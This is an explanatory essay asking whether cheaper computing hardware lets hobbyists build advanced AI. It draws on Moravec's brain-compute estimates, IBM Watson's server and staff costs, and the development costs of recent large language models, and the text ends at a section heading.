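# Falling hardware costs and the hobbyist AI developer: does cheap compute change who builds advanced AI, and why they build it?

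## What is the argument from cheap hardware?

The argument from cheap hardware is that once private buyers can afford computers that used to cost millions of dollars, people working alone will come to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems that only companies, universities and governments could build before, and will build them for their own reasons. The argument centres on hobbyists, people who build or adapt AI systems with their own money and time, outside any employer or funded project. Leading developers, by contrast, are the organisations that train AI systems at or near the best performance of the day.

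Chess is the familiar precedent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with 256 purpose-built chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) recalled that programs such as Deep Fritz soon played about as well on desktop PCs. IBM's Watson had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he asked how long it would be before a computer that could do so would fit behind the podium. Cheap hardware let individuals run champion-level chess programs on their own PCs, but Deep Fritz was a commercial product rather than something they had built themselves.

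In steps, the argument runs as follows, with the question that tests each step.

1. The hardware for a given AI capability gets cheaper. *Test: how fast does the cost of a given capability fall?*
2. Hardware is the main barrier to building that capability. *Test: how much of a project's cost is hardware and how much is staff, and can AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) stand in for the staff?*
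3. So individuals become able to build it. *Test: do small builders gain on the leading developers, and what can one person build or run today?*
4. Individuals have other motives than companies, universities and states. *Test: do hobbyists in fact build AI for different reasons?*
5. So the motives behind advanced AI change. *Test: do the differences matter in practice, including for dangerous capabilities and for regulation?*

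Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions. Step 5 also depends on an unstated premise, that individuals will build a noticeable share of advanced systems and not merely be able to. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, so this is a reconstruction. The claims about price and about hardware being the barrier come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to making the claim about motives.

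### Basic concepts

Compute is the amount of calculation that a job takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute is a total, like the kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOPS) and is comparable to watts.

Price-performance is the calculation per second that a dollar of hardware buys, much as a shopper might compare printers by pages per minute for each dollar. If *p* is the price-performance and a machine works for *T* seconds before its owner replaces it, each dollar yields *p* × *T* operations. A job of *C* operations then costs

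*C* / (*p* × *T*)

dollars in hardware. Doubling *p* halves the bill. So does a better method that halves *C*, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Salaries, data and electricity do not appear in the formula at all, and step 2 of the argument treats them as minor.

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers from data. For example, a company making dictation software has its computers process many hours of recorded speech and adjust the parameters until the transcripts are accurate. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Inference is running the finished model, as when a phone turns a spoken message into text. Fine-tuning is further, much cheaper training that adapts an existing model. A clinic might fine-tune general dictation software to recognise the names of drugs. An open-weight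 model is one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run, so a person could use an open-weight dictation model offline on a laptop.

### Affording the hardware for what?

Whether a developer can afford the hardware depends on whether they want to train, adapt or run a model. Moravec noted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that developers had spent months or years training the speech programs of the day, while each customer's copy arrived already trained. He expected robot manufacturers to do the same, training on large factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, then copying the results into many robots with modest processors.

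Suppose the factory's training takes three months. Someone who owns only the robot's processor can run the finished program immediately, but repeating the training on that processor would take 1,000 times as long, or 250 years.

Fine-tuning lies in between. It takes a small fraction of the computation used to train the original model, but it starts from parameters that somebody else has paid to produce. A person who adapts or runs an open-weight model therefore depends on a developer's decision to release it, however cheap hardware becomes. This also bears on the conclusion about motives, because a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model changes a copy, and whoever trained the original decided what went into it. If "build" in step 3 means "train from scratch", hardware would have to become much cheaper for the claim to hold. If it means "run", the claim is much easier to meet but has little bearing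 on who makes advanced AI.

### Moravec's hardware argument

Moravec wanted to know how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. He began with the retina, whose job resembles that of robot vision programs. A human retina seems to process about ten images per second, each of a million points, and a vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point:

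10 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which he put at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. As a check, he estimated that Deep Blue's chess chips were worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

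The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec thought a human-like machine would need, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He doubted that anyone would tie up such a computer to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach the required power before 2030.

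He had not always set the price so low. An early essay of his, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, put the gap between computers and nervous systems at a factor of a million and held that engineers could close it in ten years. Later Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his forecasts had moved:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
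|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About a million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Over successive versions of his argument, Moravec raised his estimate of the necessary computing power a hundredfold, while the price of the machine he had in mind fell from billions of dollars to a thousand. The early versions assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories. No such effort came, so he waited for the price to drop. In his account, cheap hardware makes up for the lack of funders, and amateurs play no special part. He expected commercial research to grow in importance as personal computers improved.

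### Is hardware the main barrier?

Moravec argues from history that hardware sets the pace of AI. By his account, the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and the field made little progress. After 1990, the power available to individual programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

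The same history poses a problem for the hobbyist version of the argument. Over those thirty years, the price of roughly 1 MIPS fell from millions of dollars to $1,000. The savings bought machines for more research groups, but hardly any group got a faster one. Access to computing spread widely, yet by Moravec's account AI made no progress.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names what happened before and after 1990. The access effect is that falling costs let more actors reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that falling costs also let anyone who keeps spending reach a higher level. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches a capability first. After further gains in efficiency, an investor with a mid-sized budget reaches it too, and by then both can go well beyond it. Step 3 of the argument is a claim about access. Whether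 it is also a claim about *advanced* AI depends on whether "advanced" means a fixed level, such as beating Kasparov, or the best performance of the day.

Others doubted that hardware was the barrier. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) reduced the hardware argument to two premises. Critics usually attack the premise that cheap processors will lead to working software, according to *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk.

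In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the claim that progress follows the power of the typical researcher's computer. If it does, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? He added that Moravec's success stories, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because processing speed seemed to limit progress there. Those researchers preferred problems limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help much.

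Moravec still called computing power the "pacing factor", but he answered with a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with support. The computer starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. That millionfold increase takes about 20 halvings, so 1,000 researchers with baseline machines have the necessary hardware in year 20. If the same hardware budget goes to only 125 researchers, they have it in year 17. If it goes to ten, each with a $10 million machine, they have it in year 14.

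Moravec thought the ten would not succeed because they could not get through enough trial and error. Many contributions depend on luck, he thought, and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". The model omits the hobbyist but is simple to extend. One person with one baseline machine gets the hardware in year 20, along with everybody else, and makes about a thousandth of the field's attempts. Hanson replied that a complete model would need a production function, giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing power and researchers. Step 2 of the argument amounts to saying that the number of researchers hardly matters in that function, which even Moravec, the best-known defender of the hardware view, did not argue.

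The need for specialists is another obstacle for small teams. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* quotes Anders Sandberg's point that a project needing experts in many areas has a minimum size, and that a small group that hires the missing experts is no longer small. Tomasik tentatively estimates that even Watson, a far narrower system than anything Moravec had in mind, took 15 people about four years.

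### How cheap is cheap enough?

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, returned to Moravec's figures in 2015. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converted his estimate to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Hardware then cost about $10⁻¹³ for each FLOPS sustained for an hour, so running a brain's worth of computation would have cost

3 × 10¹³ × $10⁻¹³ = $3 per hour.

Grace reasoned that if Moravec's number was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong. Moravec's estimate of the brain may well be the mistaken one. Ray Kurzweil's estimate implied a cost of $1,000 per hour, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating the brain in detail ran from $100,000 to $1 trillion per hour. Even if prices fall steadily, a range that wide leaves the date of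 affordable brain-scale hardware uncertain by about half a century.

Grace also disagreed with Moravec about how much a buyer would pay. Moravec's threshold was $1,000. Grace argued that a computer that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million, so somebody would build one by the time it cost that much, at the latest. Grace estimated that prices fall tenfold every four years, so a thousandfold drop takes twelve years. For hobbyists, this delay matters more than the exact brain estimate. A buyer with $1 million and a use for the labour can afford the system twelve years before a buyer with $1,000, and the gap stays the same as long as both budgets and the rate of decline hold steady.

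### Bostrom on whether hardware progress is good

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that advances in computer hardware are mostly unwelcome. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarizes his reasons. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also makes brute-force methods practical, so builders need less understanding of what they are building. Finally, it makes a hardware overhang more likely, in which far more computing power is available than the first human-level program needs. The change that follows would then be faster and harder to correct.

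Bostrom's remaining point is that cheap hardware reduces the advantage large projects get from being able to pay for more powerful computers. He says this might increase the danger if larger projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to pursue morally acceptable aims. The reading-group post states without qualification that small projects are less likely to be safety-conscious. A "small project" here could just as well be a start-up or a university group as a person at home.

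He also sees some benefits. A faster transition makes it more likely that one actor ends up in overall control, which could prevent disastrous failures of coordination. He reaches his verdict from what he calls the impersonal standpoint, which does not favour people alive today over those who might live later, but faster progress looks attractive for people who would otherwise die before the technology arrives.

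Kenzi Amodei, quoted in the reading-group post, thought the conclusion probably right but questioned parts of the reasoning. Bostrom treats the dangers of waiting as small compared with those of AI. Amodei objected that nobody has detected another civilisation spreading through space, which suggests that some step towards doing so is extremely hard to survive. A runaway AI would probably spread visibly too, so it does not explain well why none has been detected, and other dangers may deserve more weight than Bostrom gives them. Amodei also doubted Bostrom's view that existing hardware is enough for most of the ways computers help people communicate and deliberate, since people in the 1960s could have thought the same about theirs.

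Bostrom's conditional does not establish step 4, which compares individuals with institutions of every kind. Unusual ambitions also do not necessarily lead people to work alone. Tomasik remarks that power-hungry people generally head for Wall Street, K Street or Silicon Valley rather than a basement. Different motives would lead to step 5 only if hobbyists trained advanced systems themselves, or altered existing ones enough that their own purposes made a difference.

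## How much of an AI project's cost is hardware, in IBM Watson and today?

Cheaper hardware puts a project within an individual's reach only if hardware makes up most of the bill. If a project spends $1 million on computers and $9 million on salaries, free computers would still leave a bill of $9 million, far beyond a hobbyist's means. IBM's Watson is a good case because its builders have described both the servers and the team. The servers that ran Watson on *Jeopardy!* made up roughly 13 to 21% of the combined cost of servers and staff. For four large language models (models that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text) released between 2020 and 2023, hardware made up about half or more of the cost.

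### Watson's servers

Watson played on 90 IBM Power 750 servers. Each had 32 processor cores, the units that carry out a program's instructions, so the whole machine had 2,880. Dow (2011), in *A Hardware & Software Overview*, put the retail price of a similarly equipped server at $34,500:

90 × $34,500 = $3.105 million

An outside buyer would have paid about this much, plus the cost of storage and the network switch that joined the servers. IBM made the servers itself and presumably paid less.

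Dow put Watson's speed at around 80 trillion operations per second, more than twice Moravec's estimate for the human brain, yet what IBM had built was a system that was very good at answering quiz questions.

### Watson's staff

Accounts differ on how many people built Watson and how long it took. David Ferrucci, who led the project, recalled in NASA's *ASK Magazine* that he persuaded about a dozen scientists to join, that the team grew to 25, and that the work took almost four years. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports a core team of about 20 researchers after three years. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports about two dozen researchers and less than four years.

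Two later accounts give a larger team than Tomasik's figure of 15 people. According to KQED's *IBM's Watson Computer and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a write-up of a talk by Ferrucci, 27 IBM researchers worked with him over four years. IBM's own history, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, gives more than two dozen people and five years. Tomasik gave four years, followed by a question mark.

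To convert staff time into dollars, we assume that a person-year costs $200,000, including benefits and office costs. This is only a round number, because IBM has not published a figure. For Ferrucci's account, we also assume that the team grew steadily from 12 to 25 people.

| Account | People | Years | Person-years | Staff cost | Servers' share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 15 | About 4 | 60 | $12 million | 21% |
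| Ferrucci and colleagues | About 20 | 3 (by 2010) | 60 | $12 million | 21% |
| Ferrucci | 12 rising to 25 | Almost 4 | 74 | $15 million | 17% |
| Brown and colleagues | About 24 | Under 4 | 96 | $19 million | 14% |
| KQED | 28 with Ferrucci | 4 | 112 | $22 million | 12% |
| IBM | More than 24 | 5 | Over 120 | Over $24 million | Under 12% |

Part of the disagreement comes from dates. A count made in 2010 misses the last months before the match, and IBM's figure of five years probably includes 2006, when Ferrucci proposed the project and his group studied whether it was feasible. A team of 15 to 25 people working for four years gives 60 to 100 person-years, or $12 to $20 million. The servers would then be 13 to 21% of the total, which is the most that free hardware could have saved. If each person-year cost $100,000 instead, the servers' share would rise to 24 to 34%, still well under half.

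For a hobbyist, the person-years matter more than the dollars. Hobbyists don't have to pay themselves, so in a sense they have no staff costs, but one person would need 60 to 100 years to do the same amount of work.

IBM would not disclose what it had spent on Watson. CNNMoney's *IBM readies Watson for post-Jeopardy life* (2011) gave two outside estimates. Eric Nyberg, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had worked on Watson, thought the project cost up to $100 million. Richard Doherty, whose firm did consulting for IBM, guessed 5 to 10% of IBM's $6 billion annual research budget, or $900 million to $1.8 billion over three years, as CNNMoney reported in a separate article.

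Doherty's estimate is hard to believe. Even its lower end is $300 million a year, or $12 million for each member of a team of 25, so it must either include much more than the Watson team or be far too high. Nyberg's estimate is more plausible, and Tomasik reports rumours of a similar total, $50 to $150 million. If the true total was $100 million, the 90 servers were about 3% of it. Nyberg's upper figure is still about four times the table's figures for servers and staff combined, so the table may well leave out large costs.

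### What the sum leaves out

The 90 servers ran the finished Watson. To develop it, the team also used what Brown and colleagues describe as a cluster of hundreds of high-end servers, which may or may not have included the 90. Before that, Watson ran on a few racks of Blue Gene/P, an IBM supercomputer, according to *Humans Fight, But Watson's Chips Beat Quiz Champs* (Morgan, 2011). IBM switched to the Power 750 only in 2010.

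If the development cluster had 300 servers and each cost as much as a Power 750, the hardware bill would be $10.4 million, or 34 to 46% of the total. With somewhere between 350 and 580 servers, hardware would have cost as much as staff. The 13 to 21% covers only the hardware that ran Watson, so the share for all the project's hardware was probably higher.

The omissions also include labour. IBM had already started work on UIMA, a framework for programs that analyse text, and had its own database software, DB2. The team also used free software that outside programmers had written, such as Linux and Hadoop. University researchers contributed too, including Nyberg, a professor at Carnegie Mellon. A hobbyist could have downloaded the free software but would not have had such researchers to consult.

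Electricity is a very small part of the cost. Watson used about 80 kilowatts, according to KQED, so running it day and night for a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about $70,000, not counting cooling.

### Speed and capability are different things

Most of the $3.1 million paid for speed. To see why, it helps to know how Watson arrived at an answer. Dow's slides describe these steps:

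1. Watson analyses the clue to work out what kind of thing it asks for, such as a person or a country.
2. It searches its stored texts and produces several hundred candidate answers.
3. A quick filter cuts these to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate, it searches again for passages that support it.
5. More than 50 scoring programs rate the evidence. One might check whether the dates fit, another whether the candidate is the right type of thing.
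6. Watson merges duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combines the scores into a single confidence for each candidate. Machine learning on old questions sets the weights.

Steps 4 and 5 take up most of the work, and Watson can do them for each candidate separately. A hundred processors can therefore check a hundred candidates at once. A do-it-yourself guide on IBM's support site gives the effect on response times:

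| Hardware | Cores | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 1 | 2 hours |
| One Power 750 server | 32 | Under 4 minutes |
| One rack of ten servers | 320 | Under 30 seconds |
| All 90 servers | 2,880 | Under 3 seconds |

The times fall almost exactly in proportion to the number of cores. Two hours is 7,200 seconds. Dividing that by 32 cores gives 225 seconds, or 3 minutes 45 seconds, and dividing it by 2,880 cores gives 2.5 seconds.

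So a single $34,500 server could in principle have given the same answers as the $3.1 million machine. It would have been too slow to win on television, where a contestant has about three seconds to decide whether to press the buzzer, but someone who wanted answers at home could have tolerated a four-minute wait. Dow told his audience that most organisations did not need three-second responses and could buy less hardware.

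Watson kept its roughly one terabyte of text in working memory because disks were too slow. Its 90 servers had 16 terabytes of memory in total, an average of about 0.18 terabytes each, so one server could not have held the text. A single-server Watson might therefore have taken longer than four minutes unless its owner added memory or used fewer sources.

The Watson team could test whether its methods gave good answers well before it could produce those answers quickly. Ferrucci wrote that more than two years into the project, after a lot of progress on the algorithms, Watson still took about two hours per question. A separate infrastructure group then reduced that time.

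### Why development needed a cluster anyway

Someone who only wants to run Watson can wait four minutes. A developer has to ask thousands of questions after each substantial change to find out whether the change helped. Brown and colleagues report one such test on 3,508 clues that Watson had not met before, of which the full system got 71.1% right. From the timings above, a test of this size would take:

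- on one core, 3,508 × 2 hours = 292 days;
- on one server, 3,508 × 225 seconds = 9.1 days;
- on 90 servers, 3,508 × 2.5 seconds = 2.4 hours.

The last figure fits Brown and colleagues' remark that their cluster could run an experiment of several thousand clues in a few hours. In a year, a developer with one server could complete 40 such experiments, while a team with 90 servers could complete about 3,600.

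Could a hobbyist simply use fewer questions? One hundred would take a single server just over six hours. The trouble is that chance would then hide most improvements. If a system's true accuracy is 71%, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / *n*)

which is 4.5 percentage points for 100 questions and 0.8 points for 3,508. Comparing two versions on the same questions cancels some of the noise, and Brown and colleagues found that a few thousand questions were typically enough to detect a difference of half a point. With a hundred, a developer would have little chance of noticing an improvement of that size.

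Individual improvements to Watson were often small. When Brown and colleagues removed all 50 evidence scorers at once, accuracy on 3,508 clues fell from 71.1% to 50.0%. Removing just one scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and the drop was rarely statistically significant. To assess individual scorers, the researchers therefore had to remove whole groups or add one scorer at a time to a much simpler version of the system.

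The variety of the questions is partly responsible. Ferrucci and colleagues looked at 20,000 *Jeopardy!* clues and found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver". The 200 most common covered less than half of the clues, so writing separate programs for types such as countries and films would not have got far. According to Dow, Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for less than 2% of clues.

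This kind of progress takes both hardware and staff time. The Watson team had hundreds of servers, and staff time was the scarcer of the two. The team grouped Watson's mistakes by cause and estimated how much eliminating each cause would improve accuracy. In one case, Watson could not tell whether a clue about *Ivanhoe* called for "him" or "her". The researchers found that such clues were very rare and left the problem alone. Brown and colleagues explain that these estimates helped them choose between solutions competing for resources, "mainly researcher time".

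Ferrucci's account supports this. His 2006 feasibility study concluded that enough computing power was already available, but the project had trouble finding people. Executives had offered it around the company for several years, most researchers thought it impossible, and he says he was the only one willing to lead it. He assumed that no single algorithm would be enough, so he designed the system to let different researchers write competing programs independently. Those programs came to more than 500,000 lines of Java in over 130 components. This approach suits a team of 25 but is very hard for one person to copy.

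### "Watson Jr." in the basement

In the week of the broadcast, an IBM blogger proposed a version of Watson that one person could build. His guide on the company's site, originally titled *How to build your own "Watson Jr." in your basement*, began with a shopping list of three ordinary PCs, each with a four-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The software, including Linux, Hadoop and UIMA, was free.

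The guide went through the roles in IBM's team and decided which ones a hobbyist could do without:

| Role at IBM | In the home version |
|---|---|
| Game strategy (betting, choosing clues) | Dropped |
| Search optimisation (answering within three seconds) | Dropped |
| Speech synthesis | Optional |
| Team lead and project management | Kept |
| Systems (connecting the hardware) | Kept, with fewer parts |
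| Algorithms | Kept |
| Question parsing, annotations and information sources | Kept |

The two roles the guide dropped were about winning a quiz show. It kept nearly all the work that made Watson's answers good, and one person had to do all of it. The guide's advice on the algorithms was "I hope you know computer programming!" It also limited the task to a few simple forms of question, such as "Who is …?" and "Where is …?", and warned that the result would be slower and less clever than the Watson on television.

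The free software did not include DeepQA, the code that generated and scored Watson's answers. Morgan warned readers that they could not build their own *Jeopardy!* champion from Hadoop and UIMA alone. The algorithms had taken years to develop, largely by trial and error, and IBM was saying little about them.

If IBM had released DeepQA, a hobbyist could have run Watson at home, provided memory was no obstacle. Three PCs with 12 cores between them, each core as fast as one of Watson's, would have needed about ten minutes per question. Improving Watson would have been slower, because running the 3,508-question test would have taken 24 days. The barrier to running Watson at home was access to the software more than the price of the hardware, and an open-weight model removes that barrier.

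According to a note from 2014, the author meant the guide as a summer project for college students. IBM later worried that businesses might think they could build such systems from free software and their own code, so it asked him to change the title and recommended its own products instead. Because IBM was selling those products, its advice is weak evidence of how well a home version would have worked.

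### Cost shares in leading language models

Hardware accounts for a larger share of the cost of a large language model than it did for Watson. This is probably because developers of large language models spend far more of their effort on training, which takes huge amounts of computation, whereas programmers wrote Watson's components one by one.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the full development costs of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Each estimate has three parts.

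The staff cost estimate multiplies the share of a full-time job each contributor did by the length of the project and by typical pay. The contributors are the people listed in each model's published report, and their estimated share had a median of 20% for most of the models. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including benefits and equity (shares in the company).

A company can reuse its chips after a project ends, so Cottier and colleagues amortised the hardware cost, counting only the value the chips lost while they were being used for each model. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year because newer chips offer more for the money.

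**Energy.** They estimated the electricity that the chips and the data centre's cooling and power systems used.

| Share of development cost | Counting equity | Leaving equity out |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

(The paper gives 21% instead of 19% in another passage.) The estimates leave out the costs of data, data-centre buildings and the people who run them.

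Counting equity raises staff costs considerably because AI companies pay much of their researchers' compensation in shares. When equity is excluded, hardware cost nearly twice as much as staff, or more, in every case. When it is included, staff account for 49% of Gemini Ultra's cost, about the same as hardware. Cottier and colleagues thought that figure unusually high. Google designs its own chips and gets them cheaply, and the Gemini report lists 941 contributors, many of whom probably did very little on the model.

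Watson's servers have to be accounted for in the same way before the two cases can be compared. The $3.1 million was their purchase price, and IBM still had them after the match. If they lost 28% of their value over a year's use, they cost the project about $860,000, or 4 to 7% of the total including staff. This estimate is rough because the 28% rate comes from later AI chips and the calculation leaves out the development cluster. Even so, these details can't account for the whole gap between Watson's hardware share and that of the language models.

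### What would free hardware leave?

The larger hardware's share of a project's cost, the more a given fall in hardware prices reduces the total. Whether hobbyists can afford the project still depends on how much cost remains.

Cottier and colleagues put the amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million. If that was 47 to 64% of the total, the total was between $141 million and $191 million. Subtracting the hardware leaves $50 to $100 million, nearly all of it for staff. The same calculation for GPT-3, with $4 million of hardware, leaves roughly $2 to $5 million.

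Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, hardware costs rose more than twentyfold and the number of named contributors rose from 25 to 284. Staff costs stayed at about the same *share* throughout, so they must have grown almost as fast as the hardware bill. Leading developers did not replace researchers with chips. They bought far more of both. (Cottier and colleagues caution against projecting the staff share forward from so few models.)

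GPT-3 had 25 contributors, the same number as Ferrucci's team. The comparison is loose because many of GPT-3's contributors probably worked on it only part of the time, but it suggests that the smallest of these projects needed a group of specialists rather than one gifted programmer.

Cheap chips are also only part of cheap hardware. Averaged across the leading models they studied, Cottier and colleagues divided the hardware and energy cost of the final training run as follows:

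- AI chips, 44%;
- the rest of the server, 29%;
- the network that connects servers into a cluster, 17%;
- energy, 9%.

If chips became free and nothing else changed, more than half of this cost would remain. A hobbyist with one graphics card doesn't have to pay for a network to connect chips, but anyone who wants to train across thousands of them does.

Amortised figures also leave out an obstacle for newcomers, which is the upfront price of the hardware. The final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million in lost chip value and energy, but buying the hardware would have cost around $800 million. A company that keeps its chips busy for years can spread that expense over many projects. Someone with a single project has to rent instead, and Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those calculated with their own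 method.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Published figures for training costs often include only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before that run, developers train smaller models to compare methods, tune settings and rule out ideas that fail. The computing used for this is experiment compute, and it serves the same purpose as running thousands of test questions on Watson's cluster.

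Cottier and colleagues assumed that a whole project, including evaluation and fine-tuning, uses between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final training run. They based this range on records from three large models, GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and on how Meta used its AI infrastructure. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost from $40 million for the final run to $90 million for the whole project. More than half of the hardware cost therefore falls outside the final run, but this share depends on the assumed range, and OpenAI has not published the real figure.

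Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or answering users. If so, experiments used more compute than the final runs, and the two together used over twice as much as the final runs alone. That is consistent with the upper part of Cottier and colleagues' range, but the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI's covers all of the company's compute for a year, including research towards models that it might never release.

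Developers who come later don't have to repeat all of the experiments. If the leader publishes a method that works, a follower can adopt it and skip the failed attempts. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its methods for its V3 model, and Epoch AI identifies three techniques that helped the model use a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best open model.

But the tenfold saving is in compute, which excludes salaries. A compute figure for a finished model usually also excludes the trials behind its techniques. A developer following the published method can use the figure to estimate roughly what one run would take, but not the cost of building DeepSeek's model from nothing. That developer would also need some experiments to check that the method works with their data and hardware.

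A hobbyist can avoid paying for experiments on last year's methods more easily than on this year's, because leading developers may keep their newest methods secret. IBM, for example, published many articles about Watson but kept DeepQA's code private.

### Has hardware overtaken staff?

Hardware cost more than staff for the four language models, though the two were nearly equal for Gemini Ultra when equity is counted as pay. For Watson, staff cost more unless the development cluster was several times the size of the machine used on television. The balance changed when developers moved from hand-written components to large-scale training, which let them turn extra computing power directly into better performance.

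Data on models from 2020 to 2023 can't establish how costs divide between staff and hardware in 2026, because pay and computing budgets can both change quickly. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in hardware and energy by the start of 2027 if the trend since 2016 continued. Staff costs would match that sum at about 3,000 person-years using their median pay figure of $330,000, or at 1,000 person-years if each person cost $1 million a year. Large companies can employ people on that scale, so very high pay could bring the staff and hardware shares close together again, particularly if a developer's best researchers receive most of their pay in equity.

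Hardware's share has grown even though each unit of computing power has become cheaper, because leading developers have responded to lower prices by buying much more of it. A hobbyist who wants to build a model like GPT-3 benefits from those prices without having to match that spending. But as the $4 million hardware bill shrinks, staff make up a growing share of the remaining cost, and the hobbyist has to get that work done without hiring, whether by copying published methods, starting from an open-weight model or using AI agents.

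## How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall?

Better methods have probably lowered the cost of AI faster than better chips have. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year. The compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about threefold a year, according to a widely cited estimate, but it may fall much faster. The price of running a model with a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

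Forecasts often confuse these three declines. Better chips and better methods both cut the hardware cost of training a model, and their gains multiply. The price of inference already reflects both, along with the seller's profit margin, so multiplying all three rates together would count the same savings twice.

### Hardware price-performance

Grace's 2015 estimate, a tenfold fall in price every four years, matched the average of the previous quarter-century. AI Impacts (2017) then checked whether prices were still falling that fast. It focused on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed to draw images and can do many calculations at once, because they gave the most calculation per dollar. One dataset, which combined the chips' theoretical top speeds with their launch prices, suggested a tenfold fall every 10 to 16 years. The other, from Passmark, a site that collects test results,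 suggested one every 12 years.

At the slower rate, a buyer with $1,000 waits 30 to 48 years longer than a buyer with $1 million, instead of 12.

Grace (2017) thought the slowdown was probably real, but found conflicting figures nearly everywhere. AI Impacts also warned of a bias in the checking. The researchers caught many of their mistakes because the results looked unbelievable, so the results of any mistakes they missed probably didn't look wrong.

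Later figures from Epoch AI show faster progress. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across a broad set of GPUs, which is a tenfold increase in about eight years. For GPUs used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, or increased tenfold in about seven years.

For its newest estimate, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold in just under six. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Because the data cover only three years and one big change of chip generation, they are a weak basis for a long forecast.

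The figure also describes data-centre chips, and newer ones are better value but not cheaper. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016. It does about 200 times as much work, so it delivers about 37 times as much work per dollar, but only to buyers who can afford one. The price of an existing chip falls much more slowly. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a drop of 13%.

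Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers. An outside customer would probably pay more.

Specification sheets also overstate how fast chips run real programs, by an amount that depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips. Speed depends on numerical precision, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts speeds for 32-bit numbers, but developers now usually train models with shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Neither source includes the cost of electricity and cooling.

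### The compute needed for a given capability

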